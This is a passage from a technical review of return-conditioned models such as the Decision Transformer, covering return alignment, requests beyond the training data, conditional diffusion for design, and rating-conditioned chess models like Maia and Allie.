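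A model prompted for high returns should at least beat the average of its training data. Lee and colleagues also compared the model's three best episodes in each game with the highest score in the data, and the model was clearly ahead in a number of games. They used its best episodes because the recorded score is also a best case, so the comparison is little guide to typical play. They trained the model only once because each run took so much compute, so the variation between runs is unknown.

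Lee and colleagues kept the top 10% of trajectories in each game and trained a smaller transformer of 40 million parameters on them, with and without return labels. Filtering improved plain imitation, but the return-conditioned model trained on all the data did better than both models trained on the filtered data. A shortage of data cannot fully explain this, since the filtered set still had millions of steps per game. The results may differ from the robot results because the games use image inputs, or because the model had to learn 41 games at once.

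The model's score also rose steadily as Lee and colleagues increased its size from 10 million to 200 million parameters, while CQL's did not improve. Agents that each specialize in a single game still performed best.

### Does the model deliver the return the user asks for?

A high score on a high request doesn't show whether a model can also match lower requests. A game developer who wants opponents of every strength, for example, needs a request for a middling score to produce middling play. Return alignment measures how closely the return obtained matches the return requested.

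Chen and colleagues plotted the return the model achieved against the return requested. The two rose together in every task and matched almost perfectly in Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker. In Seaquest, the model could also respond to requests for returns higher than any in its training data, which the next section discusses.

Emmons and colleagues found a less orderly pattern with their simple network. On the Walker medium-expert dataset, it achieved returns near either the medium walker's level or the expert's, whatever the target. This explains why the return jumped when the target rose from 100 to 110. The dataset has no trajectories with returns in between, so changing the target switches the network between the two recorded behaviors instead of adjusting its return gradually.

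Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, looked for the cause inside the transformer. A transformer combines information from earlier items in the sequence by *attention*, a weighted average. They trained a Decision Transformer on recordings of a four-legged robot and measured the attention weights in its first layer when the model chose an action. Nearly all the weight went to the states, and very little to the returns-to-go. The robot collected far more reward than requested at every target they tried.

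Their redesign removes the competition for attention. It puts the returns-to-go in a separate sequence and adds two connections from it to the states and actions:

- An attention step in which each state or action draws only on the returns-to-go. The weights still add up to 1, but now all of it goes to returns.
- A scaling step, in which a small network turns the return-to-go at step j into two lists of numbers, γ and β, and applies them to the state or action at the same step. For a state this is

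$$s_j^{\sharp} = (1 + \gamma_j) \otimes \text{LayerNorm}(s_j) + \beta_j$$

LayerNorm rescales the numbers that represent the state, and ⊗ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The return can therefore change every number the network uses to choose its action. The 2019 agents used the same kind of multiplication.

Compared with the Decision Transformer, the redesign cut the average gap between requested and obtained return by 54.9% on simulated robots and by 34.4% on Atari.

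Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, changed the training instead. Their method, Q-ALIGN DT, adds a second network that estimates the value of each action, and uses it to check that higher requests lead to better actions. At each training step, the program shifts all the returns-to-go in the input by a random amount δ and compares the value Q of the model's action before and after the shift. If the request went up and the value went down, or the reverse, the model pays a penalty equal to the difference:

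$$L_{\text{align}} = \sum_i |Q(s_i, a_i^{\delta}) - Q(s_i, a_i)| \quad \text{over the steps } i \text{ where } \operatorname{sgn}(\delta)\,\big(Q(s_i, a_i^{\delta}) - Q(s_i, a_i)\big) < 0$$

If a request for 5,000 points leads to an action worth 80 and a request for 5,300 leads to one worth 74, the penalty is the difference, 6. There would be no penalty if the second action were worth 85, or any other value above 80. The method relies on the order of the values because the estimates can be badly off in offline learning. It also retains the usual imitation loss, which keeps the model close to its data.

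If the value network learned only from the recorded actions, it would estimate the value of mediocre play and be a poor guide to better play. Yang and Zhang therefore train it on the actions the model would take if conditioned on a return somewhat higher than the recorded one.

To measure alignment, they requested returns across the whole D4RL scale in steps of 100 raw points and ran 30 episodes for each target. The error is the root-mean-square difference between the requested and obtained normalized scores. The table shows results for some of their nine datasets.

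| Recordings | Decision Transformer | Return-Aligned DT | Q-ALIGN DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 29.2 | 25.2 | 12.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 19.8 | 17.6 | 1.2 |
| Walker, medium | 30.7 | 18.7 | 6.3 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 11.4 | 6.5 | 10.1 |
| Average of all nine | 21.4 | 18.6 | 9.0 |

A model that always scored 43, whatever the request, would have an error of about 30 if the requests were spread evenly from 0 to 100. The Decision Transformer's error of 29.2 on HalfCheetah's medium recordings is therefore hardly better than not responding to the request at all, and Yang and Zhang describe its behaviour there in the same way.

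This seems to contradict the near-perfect match that Chen and colleagues plotted for HalfCheetah. Part of the difference may come from the range of returns requested. A sweep across the whole scale includes expert returns, which a model trained on weak recordings has never seen and cannot achieve.

Yang and Zhang also add a small layer to the transformer to help it use the return. Without that layer, their model has the standard Decision Transformer design, and its average error is still only about 12.8. So most of the improvement comes from the training penalty, and the standard design can follow a requested return much more closely than it does after ordinary training.

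HalfCheetah's reward is mostly forward speed, so a well-aligned model can be used to control how fast the robot runs. Yang and Zhang tested this on a task that requires the robot to match a given speed. They trained their model only on the ordinary HalfCheetah medium-expert data and converted each speed into a target return by simple interpolation. The model's average return was −142, compared with −765 for the Decision Transformer, on a scale where 0 is close to perfect. A method that had trained on the speed-matching task itself and received a short expert demonstration each time reached −39.

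### Where the method stands in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the case for the plain Decision Transformer on simulated robots had become weak. Omori and colleagues conclude that it is not preferable when rewards are rare, and they cite earlier comparisons as evidence that the same is true when rewards are frequent. They exempt transformers redesigned for decision-making from this criticism.

Yang and Zhang's 2026 comparison shows how much better the redesigned versions perform. The scores below are averaged separately over the nine robot datasets and the two medium-sized AntMaze datasets. IQL, the value-based method from the previous section, uses no return label. The last three methods combine a Decision Transformer or a similar sequence model with a learned value function.

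| Method | Nine robot datasets | Medium mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 76.2 | 2.8 |
| IQL | 76.5 | 70.6 |
| QT | 89.8 | 70.5 |
| QCS | 90.3 | 80.6 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 95.2 | 80.9 |

The Decision Transformer matches IQL on the robot tasks but almost completely fails on the maze tasks, which require joining parts of different trajectories. The highest-scoring methods all use the value estimates that return conditioning was meant to avoid. This comparison comes from the paper that introduced the top-scoring method, and other groups have not yet had much time to check it.

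A model can score well and still be poorly aligned, meaning that the return it achieves differs from the target return. QT trains its model both to imitate and to pick actions with high estimated values, regardless of the target. This makes it strong at high targets, but its average alignment error is 34.2, compared with 32.8 for QCS and 21.4 for the plain Decision Transformer. These errors are acceptable only when the user wants the best possible play and does not need to set its level.

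Other recent work drops the return label. In *DT-JEPA*, Ni, Ni and colleagues (2026) argue that a return describes the future too vaguely, because very different trajectories can earn the same total. Their model learns to predict a summary of the next stretch of the trajectory from the history, and chooses actions to fit that prediction. This first stage can use trajectories without reward labels. The model then learns a task by playing new episodes with the help of a value network. Ni and colleagues report better results on D4RL than earlier Decision Transformers and other offline methods, though the new episodes give their model an advantage over purely offline methods.

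## What happens when the requested return is higher than any in the data?

People usually want a return-conditioned model to do better than its recordings. If the recordings come from a half-trained robot, the obvious request is an expert's return, which no recording contains. The training objective does not determine how a model responds to such a request. In experiments, the results have ranged from improvement to performance no better than random.

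### A label with no examples

If no recorded step has a return-to-go of 80, the average of log π(a | s, g) that training maximizes has no term with g = 80, so the network could output any action distribution at that label without changing its loss. Russo's guarantee doesn't apply to such a request, because the requested event must have some chance of happening under the behaviour policy.

Suppose a player throws a ball and scores one point per metre. The recorded throws use forces from 1 to 5 and land between 10 and 50 metres away, 10 metres for each unit of force. Two networks both fit these recordings perfectly. One has learned to divide the requested distance by 10 and does so for any request, so a request for 80 produces a force of 8. The other levels off at the highest recorded force, 5. The field may be open, or it may have a lake beyond 60 metres, where a throw scores nothing:

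| Network | Open field | Lake beyond 60 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Continues the line (force 8) | 80 | 0 |
| Levels off (force 5) | 50 | 50 |

The table contains the three possible outcomes: a real improvement, a collapse, and a plateau near the best recorded result. The recordings are identical in both fields, so more training on them cannot show which network is the better one. The design of the network determines how it continues the pattern, and the environment determines whether that continuation works. (A chess model faces the same gap when a user requests a rating above that of every player in its data.)

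### Did the Decision Transformer beat its data?

The best-known claim that a model improved on its data concerns the Atari game Seaquest. Chen and colleagues plotted the return obtained against the return requested and found that the Decision Transformer could exceed the highest return in its data when prompted with a higher one. They concluded that it is "sometimes capable of extrapolation".

Play on Seaquest was poor in both the training data and the model's own games. The target in the main experiments was 1,450 points, about five times the highest return in the data, so that highest return was about 290. The model averaged about 1,100 points, which is 2.5% of the way from random play to a professional's 42,000. When scores are this low, a small gain in skill can multiply them.

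Plain imitation, which receives no requested return, scored 2.1% on the same data. That is about 950 points, also more than three times the recorded maximum. The gap is larger in Qbert, where the recorded maximum was about 500 points and plain imitation averaged nearly 2,500. Imitation has no obvious way to score five times as much as the best recorded episode, so the recorded maximum and the test scores may be in different units. Programs that learn Atari games commonly cap each reward at 1 during training. If the recordings hold capped rewards and the test scores use the game's own points, a model can exceed the recorded maximum without playing any better than the episodes it was trained on.

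Plain imitation is a better baseline than the highest return in the data. Compared with plain imitation, conditioning on return raised the normalized score by 0.4 points in Seaquest, about the same as the spread between training runs, and lowered it by 1.9 points in Qbert.

Chen and colleagues halved the expert-level target return for HalfCheetah, a simulated robot, because the lower target worked better. They attribute this to the recordings, which fall much further short of expert performance than those of the other robots.

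### The same request given to two networks

Halving the target may not have mattered much. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, requested the full expert return from a Decision Transformer on the same HalfCheetah datasets:

| HalfCheetah recordings | Transformer, half the expert return | Transformer, full expert return | Feed-forward network, full expert return |
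|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 42.6 | 42.5 | 16.2 |
| Medium-replay | 36.6 | 34.5 | −0.4 |
| Medium-expert | 86.8 | 87.2 | 83.4 |

The first column comes from Chen and colleagues. Their transformer's performance plateaued, with almost no change when the requested return was doubled. The last column shows the simple network of Emmons and colleagues. Its performance collapsed on the two datasets without expert play, and on one of them it did slightly worse than a robot moving at random.

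Nguyen and colleagues also varied the request over a wide range on the Walker robot. Both networks followed the request up to about the best return in the data. Beyond that, the transformer stayed near its best performance on all three datasets. The feed-forward network also maintained its performance on the medium and medium-expert recordings, but its return dropped quickly on medium-replay, where most trajectories have low returns. They attribute the drop to the data, which gave the network few high-return examples from which to learn what a high label means.

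They then tested why the transformer is more robust. In a Decision Transformer, the return and the state are separate items in the sequence, so the attention layers can give the return almost no weight and still predict actions well. A feed-forward network receives both in a single input and cannot ignore one of them as easily. They built a version of the transformer that joins the return and the state at each step into one item. It followed the requested return closely within the range of the data, but its performance fell quickly when the request went beyond that range.

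The transformer's attention gives little weight to the requested return. This seems to explain both why the returns it achieves match the requested ones poorly and why it stays fairly stable when the request is impossible.

Stability doesn't guarantee a good score. When the request was always an expert's return, the feed-forward network averaged 80.4 on the six Walker and Hopper datasets and the transformer averaged 72.7. The gap was 31 points on Hopper's medium-replay recordings. The feed-forward network had a lower overall average, 64.6 against 66.7, only because of HalfCheetah.

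No single rule for choosing the target return worked best on all three Walker datasets that Nguyen and colleagues tested. They gave the feed-forward network four targets: 0.8 times the best return in the data, the best return itself, an expert's return, and twice an expert's return. The network did best with 0.8 times the best return on the medium dataset and with the best return itself on the other two. A user would therefore again need trial runs to choose a target.

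### Drift within an episode

A request that begins beyond the data moves further away as the episode goes on. Suppose that the best recorded trajectory earns 3,000 points in 1,000 steps, or 3 points per step, and the user asks for 5,000. The model plays as well as the best recording and earns 3 points at every step. The program subtracts each reward from the target:

| Steps played | Points still requested | Points the best recording still earned | Average still requested per step |
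|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 5 |
| 500 | 3,500 | 1,500 | 7 |
| 900 | 2,300 | 300 | 23 |
| 990 | 2,030 | 30 | 203 |

The model never makes up the missing 2,000 points, so they stay in the target, and there are fewer and fewer steps in which to earn them. With a target G, an episode of H steps and a steady reward r per step, the average still requested after t steps is

$$r + \frac{G - rH}{H - t}$$

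The fraction grows without limit as t approaches H. The network of Emmons and colleagues receives this average as its label. At the start the label is less than twice the highest value in the data, and near the end it is more than 60 times as high.

The Decision Transformer receives the number of points still requested. Numbers such as 2,300 do occur in the data, usually early in an episode. But the model also receives the time step, and no recording has 2,300 points remaining at step 900. By then, all of the last 20 steps in the model's history are combinations missing from the data.

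A reasonable request can also drift outside the range of the data during an episode. If the user asks for 3,000 and the robot stumbles for 200 steps without earning anything, it has to earn 3.75 points per step over the remaining 800, more than any recorded robot earned. If the model beats a modest request, the remaining target drifts downward and can even become negative. Srivastava and colleagues limit the upward drift by capping the desired return, and Lee and colleagues' multi-game model doesn't subtract earned rewards from the target.

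The drift follows from the subtraction rule, but how much harm it does is less clear. Nguyen and colleagues varied only the target at the start of the episode, so their results don't separate the effect of an initial target that is too high from the effect of the growing remainder.

### Training for requests that never occur

Since the loss leaves the response to high requests open, Nguyen and colleagues added a term that specifies it. Their method has two parts.

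The first part changes how often training uses each trajectory. It sorts the trajectories into 20 bins by return and draws from bin b with probability

$$P(b) \propto \frac{f_b}{f_b + \lambda} \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\bar r_b - \hat r|}{\kappa}\right)$$

Here f_b is the share of trajectories in the bin, r̄_b is their average return and r̂ is the best return in the data. The exponential gives more weight to bins with higher returns. The fraction reduces the weight of bins that hold only a few trajectories, so that training doesn't keep repeating the same handful of episodes. They set λ to 0.01 and κ to the gap between the best return and the 90th-percentile return.

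Suppose the best return is 100 and κ is 20. A bin with 1% of the trajectories and an average return of 95 gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.39. A bin with 30% of the trajectories and an average return of 20 gets 0.97 × 0.018 ≈ 0.018. Training therefore draws from the good bin about 22 times as often, even though the poor bin has 30 times as many trajectories.

The second part is a penalty that supplies examples for high requests. It takes the trajectories in the top 5% by return and adds a random amount ε to every return-to-go in them, enough to raise the total to at least the best return in the data and often far above it. The network then pays for any difference between its action under the inflated label and the recorded action:

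$$\left(a_t - \pi(s_t, \omega_t^{\varepsilon})\right)^2, \qquad \omega_t^{\varepsilon} = \frac{g_t + \varepsilon}{H - t + 1}$$

In effect, the model treats a request beyond the data as a request to act like the best recordings. Ideally, it would level off like the network in the ball-throwing game. The penalty also happens to handle the drift. In the table above, the points still requested at every step are 2,000 more than the best recording had left to earn, and adding a fixed ε to every label in a trajectory produces this kind of excess.

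The penalty works better when applied only to the best trajectories. When Nguyen and colleagues applied it to all trajectories, or to the better half, results on medium-replay were poor because the network learned to produce the actions of mediocre episodes when given high requested returns.

They kept the same settings for every robot dataset and always requested an expert's return. The average for the feed-forward network over the nine datasets rose from 64.6 to 76.5, a gain of 18%. The transformer gained 8%, from 66.7 to 71.9. For the feed-forward network they also tested the parts separately:

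| Version of the feed-forward network | Average over nine datasets |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 64.6 |
| Weighting only | 61.7 |
| Penalty only | 73.1 |
| Weighting and penalty | 76.5 |
| Training on the top 10% only, with penalty | 71.8 |

Most of the gain comes from the penalty, and weighting helps on average only when combined with it. Two HalfCheetah datasets account for nearly two-thirds of the total gain, with scores rising from 16.2 to 42.2 and from −0.4 to 40.4. Cloning the top 10% of the recordings gives similar scores, 42.5 and 40.6, so on this robot the method fixed the collapse but did not go beyond the data.

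Emmons and colleagues used the same type of network, tuned its targets with trial runs, and averaged about 72 on these datasets. The new method scores slightly higher without any tuning, which is its main practical advantage. Cloning the top 10% averages 74.0, and CQL still leads with 80.6.

When asked for five times the highest recorded return in Qbert and Seaquest, the unchanged feed-forward network scored −0.4 and 0.2, about the same as random play. The repaired one scored 19.1 and 1.4. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the penalty does not prevent extrapolation, since these returns are much higher than the best in the data. But plain imitation scored 17.3 and 2.1, so the doubt about the earlier Seaquest claim applies here too.

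Another option is to never request a return beyond the data. *Reinformer* (2024) has the model predict the highest return that the data support in the current state, then conditions the action on that prediction instead of a return chosen by the user.

Exceeding the returns in the data without collecting new episodes probably takes information that the return labels lack. The alignment test in Yang and Zhang's 2026 paper gives some evidence that value estimates can provide it. Plain imitation scores 43 on HalfCheetah's medium recordings. If the requests were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a model that met every request up to 43 and then stayed at 43 would have an error of about 25. Their model's error was 12.4, so it must have scored well above 43 on many of the high requests.

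### Asking for a design better than the best known one

The same problem occurs in design. An engineer has a list of materials, molecules or robot shapes with measured scores and wants one that scores higher than all of them. One approach is to train a generative model to produce a design from a requested score, then request a high score. A design is a single decision, so there is no drift, and the errors caused by going beyond the data are easier to study.

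Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, analysed this question for diffusion models, which generate an item by removing noise from a random starting point in small steps. They assume a large collection of designs without scores and a small one with scores. Their procedure learns a score predictor from the small collection, uses it to label the large one, and trains the diffusion model on the labelled designs. The user then requests a score *a*.

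They prove that the gap between a and the average true score of the generated designs is at most the sum of three errors:

- **Errors of the score predictor.** These shrink as the number of scored designs grows, and they increase with a, because a higher request relies on predictions further from the scored examples.
- **Errors of the diffusion model among valid designs.** The model learned from ordinary designs and has to generate unusual ones.
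- **Invalid designs.** Real designs obey constraints, as a protein has to fold stably. In the theory, valid designs fill only a small part of the space of possible ones, and a generated design that strays outside can lose much of its score. The bound on how far the designs stray also grows with a.

If valid designs vary in d independent ways, and the user knows how they vary, the bound on the second error is proportional to a × max(a, d). This bound grows linearly with the request a while a is below d, and quadratically above d, where the data cover the requested region poorly.

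Suppose d = 16 and the gap is at most 0.01 × a × max(a, 16), ignoring the other two errors. A request for 10 then guarantees an average score of at least 8.4, and a request for 50 guarantees at least 25. The guarantee peaks there and falls as the request increases further. A request for 100 guarantees nothing, because the bound on the gap is also 100.

This theory's guarantees for unseen scores depend on the assumption that, among valid designs, the true score increases linearly in some direction. The slope within the data therefore also holds for valid designs outside it.

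In the simulation with d = 16, the average score at first matched the request almost exactly. As the request kept rising, the score levelled off and then fell. By then the generated designs were far from the valid ones, and their scores varied more.

An image version of the test used the image generator Stable Diffusion and an arbitrary score that happened to favour colourful scenes. A separate network learned to predict the score and steered the generator towards the requested value. Each higher request raised the predicted score but widened its gap from the true score. The images became more vivid and then visibly worse, but a user who saw only the predictions would have kept raising the request.

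Later theory no longer needs a separate score predictor, but the problem remains. In *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024), the bound on the shortfall still depends on how much the requested designs differ from the data. *An Overview of Diffusion Models* (2024) calls choosing the right target value the subtle part of the method.

In *Diffusion Models for Black-Box Optimization*, Krishnamoorthy, Mashkaria and Grover (2023) request exactly the best score in the data. During generation, they amplify the effect of the label to push the designs further from the ordinary ones, much as Frans and colleagues do with the weight w. During training, they give high-scoring designs more weight, using nearly the same formula that Nguyen and colleagues use for trajectories.

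One test of the rule used a standard function of two variables with three equally high peaks. The data were points spread evenly over the plane, with the top 10% by score removed so that the model never saw the peaks. The model generated 256 points for each requested score, and some of them scored higher than anything left in the data. But both the best and the average score were highest when the request equalled the data maximum, and higher requests gave worse results.

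The model can exceed the best score in the data even when the user requests only that score. The scores of the generated points scatter around the requested one, so some are higher, and the user can measure all 256 points and keep the best. Designers can often test this many candidates, but a robot that has to act once can't, so its average result matters more than the best of many attempts.

Krishnamoorthy and colleagues report that their method had the best average rank, 2.8, of those they compared on six realistic design tasks, including superconducting materials, DNA sequences and robot bodies.

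### Collecting the missing data

If the model can play new episodes, a request beyond the data becomes a way to explore. Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022), in *Online Decision Transformer*, first train on fixed recordings and then repeat the following steps:

1. Play an episode with a target of twice an expert's return.
2. Replace the target in the stored episode with the return that the model really obtained.
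3. Add the episode to a store that initially holds the best recordings, and drop the oldest one.
4. Train on the store by imitation, as before, and play again.

For Hopper, the target is 7,200 points, twice the expert's 3,600, and the robot cannot reach it. Suppose the best recording earned 3,000 and a new episode earns 3,300. Once relabelled with the return it actually earned, that episode is a correct example of how to earn 3,300, so a request for 3,300 is no longer beyond the data. An episode that earns only 2,500 becomes a correct example of earning 2,500 and does little harm. When Zheng and colleagues left out the relabelling, performance quickly stalled at a lower level.

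The loop resembles upside-down reinforcement learning, but the requested return is much higher. Zheng and colleagues also tried lower targets, taken from the returns in the replay buffer, but these did worse than the fixed target. Targets of one to two times the expert's return worked about equally well, and higher ones did slightly worse.

New episodes help only if they differ from the old ones. The original Decision Transformer always produces the same action for the same input, so Zheng and colleagues had the network output an average action and a spread, sampled actions from that distribution, and set a minimum for the average randomness. A version without this randomness became unstable during the new training.

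The table gives average scores over ten training runs, before and after 200,000 steps of new play.

| Task and recordings | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 67.0 | 97.5 |
| Walker, medium | 72.2 | 76.8 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 68.9 | 76.9 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.7 | 42.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 40.0 | 40.4 |
| Ant in the smallest maze | 53.1 | 88.5 |

The gains are large on Hopper's medium recordings and in the maze. There is no gain on HalfCheetah, although there was room for improvement. SAC, a standard method, scored 55.7 on HalfCheetah after the same 200,000 steps, learning from scratch on new episodes only.

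Training on new episodes also changed how the model responded to requests. After training on Hopper's medium recordings alone, the return rose with the request and then levelled off, even for requests far beyond the data. After training on the new episodes, almost any request produced the same high return, so the model played better but the user lost most of the control over how well it played. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the stored episodes had become so similar that the model was close to a single policy.

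The failure on HalfCheetah fits a more general criticism. Luo and Zhu (2026), in *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients*, report that the method fails when the original recordings are of medium or low quality, and they credit the explanation to *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024). Imitation with return labels teaches the network how the action changes when the requested return changes. To improve, the network needs to learn how the return changes when the action changes. If no new episode earns more than the old ones, relabelling only produces more examples of mediocre play, and nothing in the training points to a better action.

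The 2024 paper adds a learned value network, which estimates how a change in the action would affect the return. Luo and Zhu drop imitation from the new training entirely. The model plays several short continuations from a chosen point in an episode, and training makes the actions in the better-than-average ones more likely.

For this they had to give up relabelling, which replaces the target in the model's input with the return it obtained. Their training rule divides the new probability of an action by its old probability. The model chose the action under the very high target, and they note that the return it obtained is often much lower. Suppose the old model gave an action a probability of 0.4 under the high target but would have given it only 0.02 under the return obtained. Raising the probability by 0.02 changes the ratio by 5% in the first case and doubles it in the second. With relabelling,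 these ratios became so unstable that training on Hopper eventually collapsed, and a robot hand learning to open a door made no progress.

Luo and Zhu do not relabel, and they report better results than the earlier methods for improving Decision Transformers by training on new episodes. The high target stays in the input throughout, but it no longer has to match any return in the data, because the rewards from the new episodes determine which actions become more likely.

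## How do chess models imitate players of a chosen rating?

Chess lets researchers study requests for ratings well within the training data, which are easier to judge than requests beyond it. Lichess, a free chess website, publishes billions of games with both players' ratings, including many examples of play at 1200 and 2400. People of every rating play there, so researchers can test a model against them and compare its strength with the rating requested.

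### From nine networks to one

McIlroy-Young et al. (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, sorted Lichess games into bands of 100 rating points, from 1100 to 1900, and trained a separate network on 12 million games from each band. The nine networks, called Maia, predict the next human move from the current position and the moves that led up to it. Their design comes from AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, but they learn from human games. They also omit AlphaZero's search, which explores possible continuations before each move. Adding a small search made the predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

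Maia has a separate network for each rating band, so choosing a rating means choosing a network. Each network is best at predicting the moves of players at or just above its own band. The 1100 network does best on players rated in the 1200s, predicting 50.8% of their moves correctly, and the 1900 network does best on players rated in the 1900s, at 52.9%. The networks differ moderately, with the 1100 and 1900 networks choosing the same move in 65% of positions.

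Because the networks train separately, nothing makes their predictions consistent across ratings. The 1400 network may find the right move in a position where the 1500 network blunders and the 1600 network is right again. Real players improve more steadily. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) measured consistency by counting the positions in which the predicted probability of the correct move rises at every step up in rating. That was true of about 1% of positions for Maia and 27% for Maia-2, which uses a single network for all ratings.

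Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 categories (below 1100, nine 100-point bands, and 2000 or above) and learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each. The first part of the network turns the board into features without using the ratings. The network then adds the embeddings of the player to move and the opponent to the vectors that determine how much weight its attention layers give each feature. Requests for 1200 and 1900 therefore start from the same board features but weight them differently. Changing the player's own category changed the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's changed it in at most 6%.

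Categories let the network treat each rating band differently, but they are coarse. Players rated 1400 and 1499 get the same label, as do players rated 2000 and 2600, so a user cannot ask Maia-2 to play specifically at 2500.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, replaced the categories with a sliding scale. Their model, Allie, is a transformer that reads a game as a sequence of moves. It learns one vector for a weak player, rated 500, and one for a strong player, rated 3000. The label for any rating k is a mixture of the two:

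$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{3000-k}{2500}$$

For a rating of 1500, γ = 1500/2500 = 0.6, so the label is 60% the weak vector and 40% the strong one. An entry that is 0.2 in the weak vector and 1.2 in the strong one becomes 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.6 in the label. For a rating of 1510 it becomes 0.604. Because neighbouring ratings get nearly identical labels, the model can use games at nearby ratings to learn how to play at a rating with few recorded games. The move sequence starts with two such labels, one for each player. Allie also predicts how long a human would think about the move and who will win, and the search described below uses both predictions.

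Maia-3 uses the same formula on a wider scale. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, place the weak vector at 0 and the strong one at 5000, so γ = (5000 − k)/5000. A rating of 1500 is 70% weak and 30% strong. No human is rated near 5000, so much of the scale lies beyond the data. Unlike Allie, Maia-3 represents the board as 64 squares instead of a list of moves. Its attention layers learn which squares are related in the current position, for example because a rook could move from one to the other.

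| Model | How the rating enters | Parameters | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | choice among nine networks | 92 million in total | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | one of 11 categories | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Allie | mixture of vectors at 500 and 3000 | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Maia-3 | mixture of vectors at 0 and 5000 | 79 million | 57.1% |

The last column gives the results on Allie's test set of 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, in which each player has a few minutes for the whole game. The set leaves out opening moves, which many players know by heart, and hurried moves at the end of the game.

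The sliding scale doesn't account for all of the improvement. Allie and Maia-3 receive earlier moves or positions, while Maia-2 receives only the current board. Monroe and colleagues found that adding the last seven positions improved their predictions substantially. A 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3, the same size as Maia-2, reached 56.6%, so size doesn't explain the gap.

*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) independently confirmed the order of the three older models. On the positions from Allie's test, one of several test sets, Allie scored 56.4%, Maia-2 52.3% and Maia 50.4%. The comparison did not include Maia-3.

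### Why predicting moves is not playing well

The strongest chess programs predict human moves poorly. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that versions of Stockfish, the leading engine of the time, matched human moves 33% to 41% of the time. Versions of Leela, an open-source program built like AlphaZero, reached 46% at most. Every Maia network predicted the moves of players rated 1100 to 1900 better than all of them, though any of these engines at full strength would beat every Maia network. A perfect predictor of players rated 1100 would lose most of its games against good opponents, because it would make the same mistakes as players at that rating.

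Accuracy also gives little weight to the moves that decide games. If a strong player blunders on one move in 100 and a model imitating that player blunders on three, the two extra blunders lower the model's accuracy by at most two percentage points. Over a 40-move game, however, the player has a 67% chance of making no blunders (0.99⁴⁰), while the model has only a 30% chance (0.97⁴⁰).

A model's accuracy at predicting human moves cannot approach 100%, because players with the same rating choose different moves in the same position. If players at some rating choose one move 40% of the time, another 35% and a third 25%, even a model with exactly these probabilities will predict correctly only 40% of the time. The usual accuracy figure counts only the model's most likely move, and a model that samples its moves matches people less often. In Siu and Istead's test, Allie assigned an average probability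 of 44% to the move the human played, so a sampled move would match 44% of the time.

### Strength obtained against strength requested

To measure strength directly, Zhang and colleagues put Allie on Lichess for several weeks. It played four different ways, and Maia also took part, always with the network closest to the opponent's rating. The study collected 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people. The four versions of Allie were:

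- **Sampling.** The program asks for the opponent's own rating and draws each move from the model's probabilities.
- **Greedy play.** The program always asks for 2500 and plays the most likely move.
- **Fixed search.** The program asks for the opponent's rating and explores 50 continuations before each move.
- **Adaptive search.** This works like fixed search, but the number of continuations is proportional to the time that a human would probably spend on the move. The average is still 50.

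Zhang and colleagues aimed for a model that plays at its opponent's rating, which should score 50% against beginners and experts alike. They sorted opponents into groups 200 rating points wide and converted the model's score against each group into a rating by reversing the Elo calculation. The error is the absolute difference between that rating and the group's average rating.

| System | Average error | Largest error | Rating against 1100 players | Rating against 2500 players |
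|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, sampling | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, greedy at 2500 | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, fixed search | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

Sampling worked well at low ratings. When set to 1100, Allie played at about 1134, and it was roughly an even match for opponents rated up to 2100. Above that it was weaker than its opponents, and when set to 2500 it played about 350 points below its target. It scored only 11.1% against players rated above 2400, the score the Elo formula predicts for a gap of about 360 points.

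This shortfall differs from the failures in the previous section because the training data includes players rated 2500. Only about 0.4% of Lichess players are rated that high, but Zhang and colleagues balanced the training data so that each 100-point band had roughly the same number of games. Maia's shortfall is less surprising, because its strongest network imitates players rated in the 1900s.

A perfect copy of players rated 2500 would play at 2500, so a model that falls short must be copying them imperfectly, in ways that matter more for experts. Zhang and colleagues report that the versions without search blundered pieces in ways that strong players do not. A plausible reason is that an expert's move often depends on calculating several moves ahead, and a network that answers in one pass has to predict the result without doing the calculation. When the prediction is wrong, the network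 may choose a natural-looking move that loses a piece. Beginners calculate less, so imitating them requires less of this prediction.

In the table, the error for greedy play is the distance from the opponent's rating, but the program always asked for 2500, so the average error of 328 is a poor measure of how well the model follows requests. Against opponents rated 2500, greedy play was about 240 points weaker than requested. Its rating of 1799 against opponents rated 1100 does not show that it played worse against them, because it won nearly every game and a rating based on such a one-sided score is unreliable. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2260 would score 99.9% against opponents rated 1100 and a player rated 1799 would score about 98%, a difference of one or two losses in a hundred games.

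Search closed the gap at the top. The method, Monte Carlo tree search, tries out continuations, evaluates the positions they lead to with Allie's prediction of the winner, and shifts probability towards moves that turn out well. With enough continuations its result approaches the policy that solves

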